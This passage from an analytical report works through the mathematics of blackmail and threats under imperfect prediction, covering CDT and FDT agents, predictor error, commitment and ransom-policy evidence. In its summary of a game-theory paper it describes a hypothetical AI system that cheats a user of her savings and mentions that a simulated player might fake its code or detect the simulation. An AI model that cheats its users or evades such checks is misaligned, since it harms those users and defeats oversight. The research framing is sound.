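A CDT agent reaches the same x if it expects the other versions of itself to use the same probabilities. If they always took one box, its own vote could never change the majority, so it would do better to take both in case it was the original. If they took both slightly too often, its vote would matter more, and it would do better to take one. But Neal's formula for this comparison also allows a much worse stable outcome, in which all the other versions always take both boxes. A single vote again changes nothing, so the agent takes both and wins only $1,000.

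Choosing at random gains more when the punishment is small. In the altered Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher punishes agents she expects to refuse. Suppose she runs three simulations, reads them correctly, and predicts what the majority of them do. Calculated the same way, the agent's best policy is to pay about 87% of the time. It then loses an average of $93.9 million, compared with $100 million if it always pays.

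### Punishment by a predictor who simulates

Neal doesn't apply his argument to threats. The calculations from here to the end of the next part are this report's own extension of it, and he hasn't endorsed them.

Earlier, s was the chance of harm after payment. Now let s be the victim's credence that she is the simulation, and let d be the chance that the predictor misreads what the simulation does. Assume that there is one simulation, the victim can't tell whether she is the simulation, and she cares about the original's losses as much as the original does. What happens to the simulation itself doesn't count.

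Suppose the predictor punishes predicted resisters. If the victim is the original, complying costs her c and doesn't affect the forecast. If she is the simulation, complying lowers the original's chance of punishment from 1 − d to d, which saves (1 − 2d) × h on average. A CDT agent therefore complies when

s × (1 − 2d) × h > (1 − s) × c.

The victim has no evidence about which version she is, so s can reasonably be one half. The condition becomes 1 − d > (1 + 1/r)/2. If misreading is the only source of error, 1 − d is the predictor's accuracy, and a CDT agent complies at exactly the same accuracies as EDT and FDT agents. For a CDT agent facing the researcher who misreads one result in ten, paying is better than refusing by 0.5 × 0.8 × $150 million − 0.5 × $100 million, or $10 million. Errors that occur because the original chooses differently from a correctly read simulation lower the predictor's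 accuracy but don't affect the CDT condition.

How much the simulation has to care about the original depends on r. Against the same researcher, a CDT agent pays only if the simulation would give the original's losses more than five-sixths of the weight the original gives them. If r is 1,000, as in Newcomb's problem, and there is no misreading, a thousandth of that weight is enough.

### When the simulation receives the demand

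If a blackmailer simulates her victims to predict who will pay, and threatens only those she expects to pay, she has to show each simulation her demand. A victim who sees a demand may therefore be the original, whom the blackmailer expects to pay, or the simulation, whose response decides whether the original gets a demand.

Suppose first that s is one half and the blackmailer never misreads the simulation. If the victim is the original, paying saves her h − c. If she is the simulation, paying brings the demand down on the original, who then loses c if she pays and h if she refuses. What a CDT agent should do depends on what it expects its other version to do:

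- If it expects the other version to pay, it should pay when h − c > c, which means when r is above 2.
- If it expects the other version to refuse, it should pay only when h − c > h, which is never true.

When r is above 2, both choices are therefore self-consistent, meaning that an agent has reason to make whichever choice it expects to make. Below 2, only refusing is self-consistent. In Counterfactual Blackmail, r is 1.5, so a CDT agent that thinks it may be the simulation refuses, as Soares and Fallenstein wanted it to. In Mechanical Blackmail, r is 1,000, so the agent could settle on paying or refusing.

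But the victim may also be able to infer from the demand whether she is the simulation or the original. The simulation always receives a demand, while the original receives one only if the blackmailer expects her to pay. If the blackmailer never errs, a victim who is sure to pay learns nothing from the demand, so s stays at one half. A victim who is sure to refuse should conclude that she is the simulation, because the original would not have received a demand.

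If the blackmailer can misread the simulation, s is 1/(2 − d) for a victim who would pay and 1/(1 + d) for one who would refuse. These formulas assume that the victim's credence is proportional to the average number of versions of her that receive a demand. Philosophers disagree about that rule in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where someone with no memory of earlier awakenings must judge which awakening this is.

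Suppose the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail misreads one simulation in a hundred. A victim who expects to refuse thinks there is about a 99% chance that she is the simulation. If she is the original, paying would save her $999,000. If she is the simulation, paying would very probably cause the original, who would refuse, to lose $1,000,000. Weighted by their probabilities, the saving is about $9,900 and the loss about $970,000, so she refuses. A similar calculation gives a victim who expects to pay good reason to do so.

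At this accuracy, paying is a much better policy than refusing. If the blackmailer misread only one simulation in 10,000, refusing would be better, but both choices would still be self-consistent. Refusing stays self-consistent in Mechanical Blackmail until the blackmailer misreads about a third of her simulations. A CDT agent that thinks it may be a simulation can therefore settle on refusing when paying is better, or on paying when refusing is better. An FDT agent avoids this error because it compares the two policies directly.

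### Applying a population's success rate to one person

A victim who knows that a predictor is right about 70% of people still has to decide whether that figure applies to her. Neal shows that, for a statistical predictor, this depends on what she knows about the method. If she doesn't know which category she is in and has no other relevant information about herself, she should assign a probability of exactly 70% to the prediction being right, whichever choice she makes.

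If a person knows her category and what the predictor expects from people in it, her own choice gives her no evidence about the forecast. Neal finds this flaw in a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about an oracle on a game show who is right 99% of the time. The oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She knows that students like her nearly always take both boxes, so before she chooses, she can work out that her closed box is empty.

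In the intermediate case, the victim knows her category but has no idea how people in it behave. Neal calculated the accuracy she should expect from a predictor that uses two categories and is right about 70% of people overall. If the categories are equally large, she should still expect 70%. If one contains 80% of the population, the figure is 71.7% for people in the larger category and 63.1% for those in the smaller one.

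She may also know something about herself that the predictor doesn't. If the predictor's two categories are equally large but only 20% of people share her private trait, Neal's figure for her falls to 56.2%, while for people without the trait it is about 73.5%. This difference could determine whether an EDT agent should comply if she will be punished when predicted to resist. At a punishment ratio of 5, she should comply only if the accuracy is above 60%, so someone with the rare trait should resist and most other people should comply.

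These figures assume that the victim starts with no idea how any of the groups behave. When Neal gives her some prior knowledge, her estimate can also depend on what she chooses. In his most extreme example, someone in a category containing 20% of people should put the chance of a correct prediction at 76.9% if she takes one box, but only 28.7% if she takes both.

A player can also gain private information while deliberating. She may think of what seems an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes, and doubt that a predictor who knows only her category could have foreseen it. Neal considers this kind of knowledge the biggest difficulty for his realistic version of the problem. The predictor can reduce this difficulty by keeping the categories secret, or by making them so narrow that traits rare in the population are common within them. Neal admits that only an experiment could show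 whether this would work on real people, but he thinks his argument requires only that we can imagine it working.

A good simulation would copy the victim's unusual traits and her clever argument, so being unusual gives her less reason to doubt its forecast. The forecast's accuracy depends on how sensitive her decision is to small inaccuracies in the copy. A victim who keeps changing her mind about a blackmailer's letter is probably harder to simulate than one who decided years ago never to pay. If the punishment is as large as the one in Mechanical Blackmail, even a slightly higher error rate for the indecisive victim could make paying the better policy for her.

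## When a threat is worth making

In the victim's formulas, the blackmailer threatens everyone she expects to pay, but doing so may lose her money. In Mechanical Blackmail, a payment brings her $1,000 and a refusal costs her $1,000,000, so one refusal cancels out a thousand payments. Before she sends a letter, she needs to know how likely the target is to pay, given that she has predicted payment.

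### How sure the threatener has to be

Let g be the threatener's gain from a payment and k her cost of carrying out the threat after a refusal. If v is the probability that someone she expects to pay really will, a threat earns her v × g on average and costs her (1 − v) × k. It is worth making when

v > k/(g + k).

Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays and spends $500 if she has to press the button, so the threat is worth making if she thinks the chance of payment is above one in three. The researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail would gain $100 million or lose $150 million, so she needs to be 60% sure of being paid. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail needs to be about 99.9% sure.

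These figures are for one-off threats. A threatener who expects a punishment to frighten later victims should subtract that benefit from k. If the benefit is larger than the loss from punishing, k is negative, and the threat is worth making even to someone who is certain to refuse.

### How common payers are

A blackmailer whose forecasts are right 99.9% of the time can still lose money in Mechanical Blackmail if few people would pay. If only 1% would, then out of 100,000 people, 1,000 would pay and 99,000 would refuse. She correctly identifies 999 of the payers and mistakes 99 of the refusers for payers, so about 91% of her 1,098 forecasts of payment are right. Sending all 1,098 letters would bring in $999,000 and cost her $99 million, a loss of about $89,000 per letter.

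Her confidence therefore depends on the share of people who would pay, w, as well as on her error rates. The calculation is simplest in odds. Before she makes a forecast, the odds that a target would pay are w/(1 − w). A forecast of payment multiplies those odds by (1 − b)/a, which is a payer's chance of producing that forecast divided by a refuser's. The threat is worth making when

w/(1 − w) × (1 − b)/a > k/g.

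If 1% of people would pay, the odds start at 1 to 99 and she needs to raise them to 1,000 to 1, so her error rate would have to be below about one in 99,000. If 90% of people would pay, an error rate of one in 113 would be enough.

### When a threat is worth both making and obeying

The ratio (1 − b)/a also appears in the victim's rule, since paying is the better policy when it is below h/c. Combining the two rules gives a condition that is a derivation from these formulas, not a result from the literature. A threat to predicted compliers is worth both making and obeying when

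(k/g) × (1 − w)/w < (1 − b)/a < h/c.

With equal numbers of payers and refusers and equal error rates, this becomes

k/(g + k) < p < h/(c + h).

Below this range, the forecast isn't reliable enough to make the threat worthwhile for the threatener. Above it, the forecast is so reliable that victims do better to refuse. If the threatener gains exactly what the victim gives up (g = c), the range exists only when carrying out the threat hurts the victim more than it hurts the threatener (h > k).

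Neither Mechanical Blackmail nor Counterfactual Blackmail meets this requirement, because both sides lose the same amount from the punishment. If half of people would pay, the blackmailer should start sending letters at exactly the accuracy at which refusing becomes the better policy. The table shows how this changes with the share of people who would pay, assuming equal error rates and certain punishment.

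| Share of people who would pay | Alice's threat is worth making above | The researcher's threat is worth making above | The Mechanical Blackmail threat is worth making above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.99999 |
| 10% | 0.818 | 0.931 | 0.9999 |
| 50% | no skill needed | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| 90% | no skill needed | no skill needed | 0.991 |
| **Paying is the better policy below** | **0.909** | **0.600** | **0.999** |

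As long as more than about 5% of people would pay, at some level of predictor accuracy Alice profits from threatening and it makes sense for Bob to pay. The threshold is this low because Alice loses a twentieth of what Bob loses if she presses the button. In the other two puzzles, more than half of people would have to be willing to pay.

The share of payers can also change in response to the threats. If the blackmailer's accuracy is above the victim's threshold, people who compare paying with refusing will switch to refusing. As payers become rarer, she needs a more accurate forecast for threats to remain worth making, and she may eventually have to stop. If her accuracy is below the victim's threshold, people have reason to switch to paying, which makes her threats more profitable.

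A threatener with a poor forecast can also make the punishment less certain. If she punishes a refusal with probability q, a refusal costs her q × k on average and costs the victim q × h, so both ends of the range shrink by the same factor. Suppose a blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail is right 95% of the time and 90% of the population would pay. If her program always publishes the information after a refusal, she loses about $4,800 per letter on average. If it publishes after only one refusal in ten, she gains about $410 per letter. Her victims should still pay, because a policy of paying costs them $950 on average, compared with $5,000 for a policy of refusing.

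### Choosing a stricter cut-off

The blackmailer can also choose how much evidence she requires before she treats someone as a payer. If she requires more, she threatens fewer refusers, which lowers a, but she also misses more payers, which raises b.

In the next example, the threatener gives each target three independent tests, each right 90% of the time. She faces 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers. A victim who pays gives her $1,000. A victim who refuses loses $100,000 and costs her $20,000.

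| She threatens people when payment is the result of | Payers threatened | Refusers threatened | Her total gain | Average cost of paying | Average cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one test | 999 | 271 | −$4,421,000 | $999 | $27,100 |
| at least two tests | 972 | 28 | $412,000 | $972 | $2,800 |
| all three tests | 729 | 1 | $709,000 | $729 | $100 |

The blackmailer earns most with the strictest cut-off, although it makes her miss 271 payers. Relaxing it to two tests would add 243 payers and 27 refusers. The payers would bring in $243,000, but the refusers would cost $540,000. The looser rule is still profitable overall, so a blackmailer who looked only at her total gain could wrongly choose it. She should check whether threatening the borderline cases is profitable on its own.

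But the strictest cut-off, which earns her the most in the short run, is also the only one of the three under which her victims do better to refuse than to pay. If they know her rule and choose their policies accordingly, they will refuse. A blackmailer who plans to stay in business might therefore prefer to require only two tests. If all 2,000 people then decided to pay, she would collect from 1,944 of them.

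### Commitments seen through noise

A policy of refusing protects the victim only if it affects what the threatener does. A similar problem arises in games where one player moves first and the other responds. The first mover can often gain by committing to an action that would otherwise be against his interest, because the other player sees it and adapts. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates this advantage.

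Parfit's hitchhiker shows how this can happen. Suppose the driver reads honesty correctly 99% of the time and knows that the hitchhiker is certain to pay. If he looks dishonest, she concludes that she has misread him and offers the lift anyway. But then he could refuse to pay and still get the lift, so certain payment is not an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. If each side has to do one thing with certainty, the only equilibrium is that he wouldn't pay and she drives away however he looks. The same reasoning applies at 99.9999% accuracy and fails only when she can't be wrong, because then a dishonest look proves that he won't pay.

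Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding random choices. They showed that his game always has an equilibrium with some randomness, and that when the noise is small, its outcome is close to that of a perfectly observed commitment. The hitchhiker's case also has such an equilibrium. Suppose a paid lift leaves the driver $1,000 better off, an unpaid one costs her $100, and death counts as a loss of $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker. In this equilibrium, he would pay about 91% of the time. She always takes him if he looks honest, and about 99.9% of the time if he doesn't. Because he might really not pay, she can now learn something from a dishonest look, and her rare refusals give him enough reason to pay. His average loss is about $1,010, compared with $1,000 if she could read him perfectly.

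*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reached a similar conclusion for games with more players. For almost all payoffs, at least one reasonable outcome of the game without noise has a close counterpart in the game with a little noise. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested Bagwell's prediction in the laboratory, using four versions of a game like his with signals of different quality. It found no support for the prediction among experienced players. Slight noise therefore needn't make commitment useless, although it allows outcomes in which commitment has no value.

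### Two equilibria under the same forecast

Unlike the hitchhiker's case, blackmail has two equilibria in which neither side chooses at random. In one, the blackmailer threatens a victim who would pay, and in the other, she leaves alone a victim who would refuse. Both remain equilibria at any predictive accuracy below 100%, as long as the punishment is worse than the payment.

In the first case, the blackmailer is sure that the victim pays, so she dismisses a forecast of refusal as an error and sends the letter. A victim who switched to refusing would still get the letter and would lose h instead of c. In the second case, she is sure that he refuses, so she dismisses a forecast of payment as an error and sends no letter. He therefore gains nothing by becoming willing to pay.

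Perfect prediction would rule out the first equilibrium. A forecast of refusal would always be true, so the blackmailer would not make the threat, and the victim could avoid it by switching to refusal. With a little noise, the blackmailer can disregard that forecast, and the victim loses the benefit of committing to refuse, much as Bagwell described.

This is an extreme base-rate effect. In Mechanical Blackmail, if the blackmailer believes that all but one in a million people would pay, a forecast of refusal that is right 99% of the time reduces the odds of payment only from about a million to one to about 10,000 to one. The threat is worth making at just 1,000 to one, so she sends the letter anyway. The victim's formula for the average cost of each policy assumes that she acts on her forecast, but with beliefs this firm, she has no reason to.

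The equilibrium with refusal is also the more fragile of the two, because a victim who never receives threats loses nothing by being willing to pay. If the blackmailer occasionally makes a threat when she forecasts payment, refusing remains better only when (1 − b)/a is above r. If she occasionally threatens people without consulting her forecast, paying is better whenever r is above 1. In the equilibrium with payment, either side would immediately lose by changing its strategy alone.

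Victims can try to change the blackmailer's beliefs by showing publicly that they will refuse, but if the display is too easy to make, victims who would give in can copy it. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a state that wants to convince a challenger that it would fight. The state can stake its reputation, so that backing down would damage it. If the damage would be too small, a weak state may copy a strong one and back down when challenged. The challenger then tests some states that look strong, and sometimes ends up at war with one that is. If the damage would be large enough to force even weak states to fight, the signal deters more challengers but leads to more wars with those that nothing deters. A victim who commits herself to refusing similarly risks being punished by a blackmailer who doesn't care about payment.

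A victim may also need a margin of safety if the threatener learns the victim's policy from a limited number of past responses. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies first movers who commit to acting at random with fixed probabilities and reveal them only through repeated play. In most games where the players' interests are not directly opposed, if the first mover uses the probabilities that would be best under perfect observation, even slight uncertainty about them lowers its payoff. Changing the probabilities slightly recovers almost the full benefit as observations accumulate. Similarly, a victim who refuses just often enough to deter blackmailers would do well to refuse slightly more often.

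### When prediction costs money

Besides dealing with noise, a threatener may have to pay for her forecast. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Vardy (2013) found that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first mover makes the equilibrium payoffs the same as if no one could observe him. A player who is already sure what the other has done has no reason to pay to check.

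*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies this problem for AI agents. One player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the system is honest, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it isn't, Bobble takes $150,000, including all of her savings. Without simulation, Bobble would cheat with high probability, so Alice declines.

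Alice can now hire a programmer for $7,000 to run Bobble in a sandbox. In one equilibrium, Bobble still mostly cheats and Alice walks away without checking. In another, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Blind trust gives her a 7% chance of losing $100,000, an average loss of $7,000, which equals the price of a simulation. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that whenever a player simulates only some of the time, the information from a simulation must be worth exactly what the simulation costs.

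So as simulation gets cheaper, Alice keeps simulating just as often, apart from jumps at certain prices, and Bobble cheats less. If the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player, cheap enough simulation makes possible an outcome that is better for both players. Simulation can also hurt both. In one example, two business partners keep their profits behind a password that one of them chooses. If the other could simulate that choice and steal the money, they would never start the business.

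Kovařík and colleagues don't analyse Mechanical Blackmail, but we can apply their definitions to it. Even a perfectly reliable simulation that costs the blackmailer only $100 does nothing to help the victim here. Both of the equilibria described above survive, because they prove that any equilibrium without random choices remains one when simulation is available at no subsidy. There is also a new equilibrium, in which the victim would pay 99.99% of the time, and the blackmailer simulates him 99.9% of the time and otherwise sends the letter blindly. Simulating saves her a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $1,000,000, which on average is worth the $100 it costs. Refusing gives the victim a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1,000,000, so on average it costs him the same $1,000 as paying.

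The result changes if someone pays the blackmailer even a dollar to run each simulation. She then always simulates, so a victim who would refuse never gets a letter, and refusing is the only sensible policy. Kovařík and colleagues also find that a subsidy eliminates the equilibrium that favours the simulator in a class of games that includes the Threat Game. A blackmailer might therefore prefer her victims to be harder to predict.

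These results depend on how the simulator uses what she learns. Kovařík and colleagues assume that she always chooses her best response, so she never carries out a threat when doing so would be against her interest. They acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. The assumption excludes a threatener who simulates a victim, finds that he would refuse, and punishes him anyway. Once she has made the forecast, punishing him only leaves her worse off, so punishment can be worthwhile only if her readiness to punish makes enough people comply.

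In the altered version of Counterfactual Blackmail, the researcher punishes the agents she predicts will refuse to pay. Her predictions are right 90% of the time, and each crash she causes as punishment costs her $150 million. If every agent pays, she collects $100 million from each and mistakenly punishes one in ten, for an average gain of $85 million per agent. If half of them pay, she loses an average of $25 million per agent. She needs about 61% to pay to break even, compared with making no threats and nobody paying. She also has to commit to the punishments before she knows whom she will punish, or expect them to influence later victims.

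Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the simulation is perfectly reliable and reveals even the outcome of the other player's random choices. They note that in practice a player might supply fake source code, change the code afterwards, or detect that it is in a simulation.

### Does refusing deter kidnappers?

Kidnapping for ransom offers a partial test of whether refusal prevents threats. Governments announce whether they will make concessions, and kidnappers can in principle choose their victims accordingly. Unlike sending a letter, though, taking a hostage is expensive and dangerous even if the ransom arrives. If t is that cost, including the risk of capture, a kidnapping is worthwhile only when

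v > (k + t)/(g + k).

A policy of refusing works by lowering v, the chance of a concession. It can't deter a kidnapper who doesn't know the victim's nationality, doesn't believe the policy will be followed, or gains so much from publicity that k is strongly negative.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found that concessions encourage more kidnappings. Their statistical model treats kidnappings as random events and estimates when the underlying rate changed. They applied it to three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, which say they make no concessions; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms, including France, Germany and Italy. Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' success in winning concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group. Between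 1978 and 2013, the range was 26% to 57%.

In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a university news release, Horner (2016) quotes Sandler describing conceding as "essentially trading one for one". On that estimate, a government that pays should include roughly one more kidnapping in c, which could easily make paying the worse policy. The 87% figure is the model's estimate of an increase that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided. It doesn't mean that their citizens were safer than others. Americans were the most frequent victims, with 84 kidnapped since 2001, and Sandler thinks the number would have been much higher if their government had paid.

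Jenkins (2018) reviews this and earlier research in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, written for the RAND Corporation, and finds little historical evidence that refusing concessions reduces kidnappings. The United States adopted its policy in 1973, after President Nixon publicly rejected the demands of terrorists holding two American diplomats in Sudan and the terrorists killed the diplomats. A global terrorism database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with no data for 1993), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. The next most frequent targets were British citizens, with 149 cases, followed by the French with 143 and the Germans with 108.

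If kidnappers preferred countries that pay, we might expect French and German citizens to be kidnapped most often. But these are raw counts, and Jenkins points out that there may be more Americans and Britons in dangerous places. To compare the risks, we would need to know how many people of each nationality were within the kidnappers' reach. With only about eight kidnappings of Americans a year, we also can't easily separate the effect of the policy from chance or from the wars of the period.

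Brandt and colleagues avoid part of this problem by looking at changes over time within each group of countries. But kidnappings of a group's citizens may rise for reasons unrelated to its concessions. Jenkins notes that some of the kidnappings after 2001 took place in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. Most of the ten paying countries also belong to the European Union, so the results for those two groups don't independently confirm each other.

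The groups' behaviour also differed less than their policies did. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans, 10.4% of those involving Britons and 23.8% of those involving citizens of the paying countries, according to Jenkins's summary of the study. Some of the American concessions may have come from other governments. For a kidnapper who neither gains nor loses from a refusal itself, a kidnapping is worthwhile if its cost is below the chance of a concession multiplied by its value. If the cost is 15% of that value, only kidnapping citizens of the paying countries is worthwhile. If it is 5%, kidnapping Americans is worthwhile too. The difference in policy would change only the decisions of kidnappers whose costs are between about 11% and 24% of the value of a concession.

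Jenkins gives several reasons why even that difference may not matter. Kidnappers may expect a family or employer to pay when the government won't, and American policy has never prevented this. They may also doubt the policy, since the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages released. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans, and Jenkins thinks most of these perpetrators were criminals who wanted cash and didn't care who paid. Other groups wanted publicity or used hostages as shields against bombing, neither of which required a concession.

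Many kidnappers also don't choose victims by nationality. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton's 2015 study for West Point, which Jenkins summarises, found little evidence that jihadist groups targeted particular nationalities and concluded that they often took whoever was available. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken hostage. New America counted 225 American hostages since 2001, far more than Sandler's 84, partly because it included people held by militants and pirates.

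Nationality seems to matter much more after the capture. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Westerners. New America found that al-Qaeda and its affiliates freed more than three-quarters of the 130 Westerners they kidnapped, but only two of the eight Americans. The groups' particular hostility to the United States may explain part of this difference, but it is also roughly what we would expect if kidnappers find out whether anyone will pay only after taking a hostage. People for whom no one will pay then run the same risk of capture as everyone else and a greater risk of death.

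Kidnappers who plan around a particular target seem to respond to the prospect of payment. After guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador in 1969, the government released 15 prisoners in exchange for him. Guerrillas kidnapped the German and Swiss ambassadors the following year, and the government eventually released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. In Argentina, the government refused to make concessions, so guerrillas turned to corporations, which paid. The guerrillas' demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government's refusal may have protected its officials, but partly by shifting the threat to people who were more likely to comply. Uruguay also refused to make concessions, but kidnappings continued there, many of them for publicity.

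Jenkins tentatively finds stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing them deters it. He thinks that capturing kidnappers and breaking up their organisations has the largest effect. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, but kidnappers are very likely to be caught and severely punished, and this kind of kidnapping is much rarer than in countries where kidnappers run little risk. In the formula, a high t can deter a kidnapper even when he is almost certain that the victim's family will pay.

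## Indiscriminate threats and complying some of the time

Kidnappers who take whoever is available don't predict who will pay, so a known policy of refusing can't deter them. If a victim may face both kidnappers like these and others who threaten only people they expect to pay, her best policy depends on how common each kind is.

### How many indiscriminate threats it takes

In this section, m is the share of threateners who threaten everyone, not a CDT agent's estimate of the chance that the predictor expected it to resist, as it was earlier. The other threateners threaten only those they predict will comply, and their predictions have error rates a and b. Every threatener carries out the threat if the target refuses.

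A complier then receives a threat with probability m + (1 − m)(1 − b) and loses c each time. A resister receives one with probability m + (1 − m)a and loses h each time. Complying is the better policy when

r > [m + (1 − m)(1 − b)] / [m + (1 − m)a].

If the selective threateners predict perfectly, a and b are zero and the condition is r > 1/m. In Mechanical Blackmail, where r is 1,000, paying becomes the better policy once more than 0.1% of blackmailers threaten everyone. In Counterfactual Blackmail, where r is 1.5, paying is better only if more than two thirds of them threaten everyone.

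Fewer indiscriminate threateners are needed to make paying the better choice if the selective ones also make mistakes. In the fallible version of Mechanical Blackmail that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, refusing costs $100 less on average than paying. If one blackmailer in 5,000 threatened everyone, paying would cost about $100 less than refusing.

These shares are of the threateners a person could meet, so a program that emails a million people counts for much more than a blackmailer who spends a month studying one target. Threateners who don't predict will meet many refusals, and punishing every one may not be worth it to them. If they punish a refusal only with probability q, and the selective threateners still predict perfectly, the condition for complying becomes q × r > 1/m. In Mechanical Blackmail, if 1% of blackmailers were indiscriminate but only one in twenty of those followed through,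 refusing would cost $500 on average, half the cost of paying.

### Refusing only threateners who can predict

A victim who can tell indiscriminate blackmailers from those who predict accurately can do better than always paying or always refusing. Suppose that 1% of the blackmailers in Mechanical Blackmail threaten everyone and punish anyone who refuses, and the rest predict perfectly. On average, paying everyone costs $1,000 and refusing everyone costs $10,000. Paying only the indiscriminate ones costs $10, because the others predict a refusal and never send a letter.

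A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a 2010 forum post, proposed, roughly, that you should refuse blackmail only if you believe the blackmailer can model you accurately. The commenter also saw two ways blackmailers could get around this policy.

A blackmailer who predicts well can pretend to be a poor predictor. The commenter thought that the policy would therefore work only for victims with perfect knowledge of blackmailers. Another participant replied that some knowledge is enough, as long as the victim allows for the blackmailer's incentive to deceive. The numbers in Mechanical Blackmail support this reply. The blackmailer has to be about 99.9% sure of payment, so if victims recognized the pretense and refused once in 500 letters, she would lose about $1,000 per letter on average. But suspicion also costs victims money. If a victim wrongly refuses one in 500 of the blackmailers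 who really can't predict, each threat from them costs her about $3,000 on average instead of $1,000.

The other way is for the blackmailer to predict well but commit to ignoring the prediction when deciding whom to threaten. Refusing then doesn't prevent the threat, so the victim has the same reason to pay as she would if the blackmailer couldn't predict at all. If victims do pay such blackmailers, every blackmailer has a reason to make the same commitment.

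A victim can commit to refusing and a blackmailer can commit to ignoring forecasts, but either commitment works only if the other side takes it into account. If each commits without regard to the other, the blackmailer sends the letter, the victim refuses, and both lose $1,000,000.

The victim could refuse a blackmailer who gave up using forecasts in order to get paid, but pay a mugger who never had any. To do this, she has to work out why the threat is indiscriminate, which is hard to judge from a letter, and sometimes the distinction itself is unclear. The commenter who proposed selective refusal also mentioned poison arrow frogs, whose poison takes resources to make and works by harming predators. A frog can't stop being poisonous when it meets a predator that will eat it anyway, but the poison presumably evolved because predators in general learned to stay away. A threat can therefore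 depend on how victims respond as a group, but not on what any one of them would do.

### One threatener and many victims

*Blackmail, continued*, a forum post from October 2014, describes a human case of this kind. It argues that American prosecutors pile on charges that carry absurdly long sentences so that defendants will plead guilty to something smaller and avoid a trial. To keep the threat believable, prosecutors occasionally have to try a defendant who refuses and win one of those long sentences. A defendant who announces that she will refuse any deal therefore gives them someone to make an example of.

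If every defendant followed updateless decision theory, all of them would refuse, and prosecutors would have no reason to make the threat. Even a few such defendants would be safe if everyone were rational and could read everyone else's mind, because punishing them would have no effect on the others. Neither condition holds, so the post concludes that even a perfect follower of updateless decision theory must sometimes give in.

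The number of refusers needed to stop such a threat depends on how much punishment costs the threatener. One commenter imagined ten people who follow updateless decision theory among a thousand who follow CDT, and thought the ten would still be vulnerable. Suppose Alice must threaten all 1,010 people or nobody, with the same stakes as in her threat against Bob. If the thousand pay and the ten refuse, she collects $1,000,000 and spends $5,000 on punishment, so she makes the threat. She would stop only if at least 674 people refused. With the stakes of Mechanical Blackmail, two refusers would be enough, because punishing them would cost the blackmailer $2,000,000 and the other 1,008 people would pay only $1,008,000.

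A single refuser can rarely change the outcome, but people who reason alike may be able to treat their choices as one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote and who each receive $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. If all of them are known to follow CDT, nobody votes, since each expects the others to stay at home. FDT agents all vote, because each knows that the others are reasoning the same way. By the same logic, ten FDT agents should refuse the threat with the stakes of Mechanical Blackmail, which would also protect the other thousand people. But they should pay Alice, since ten refusals wouldn't stop her and would cost each of them $10,000.

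Commenters on *Blackmail, continued* suggested that refusers could protect themselves by showing the threatener that they won't comply. This would help only if the other victims also knew that the threatener could recognise refusers. Otherwise, those victims might see a refuser go free and expect the same treatment. Another commenter compared the typical prosecutor to a short computer script that threatens everybody and seeks the harshest punishment for anyone who doesn't plead guilty, whatever they signal. Someone replied that prosecutors follow the script because it works. That is a reason to expect them to abandon it if enough defendants refuse to plead guilty, but not if only a few do.

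Mass refusal could also make each punishment harder to carry out. One commenter had seen estimates that 90% or more of American cases end in plea bargains, and thought the courts couldn't handle ten to twenty times as many trials. They recalled an attempt to organise the defendants in one district to refuse together, but not how it ended. They compared the defendants' situation to the prisoners' dilemma, because each does better by taking the deal, whatever the others do. Another suggestion was for victims to reward whoever would lose least by refusing.

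### Giving in at random

The victim can comply some of the time, rather than always or never. One proposal is to comply with a probability just low enough that no one would profit from making the threat.

The idea comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If an even split is fair and the proposer offers only $4, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 when she accepts, so on average he gets slightly less than the $5 he could have had by offering an even split. The responder still gets her $4 most of the time.

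The same rule applies to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose that if both keep going, each loses 100. If one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, both get 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is fair and gives each driver an average of 2. If one driver instead commits to going straight, the other, under this rule, swerves about 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85, so he would have done better to accept the coin toss. The other driver loses about 4 on average, compared with 100 if he never swerved.

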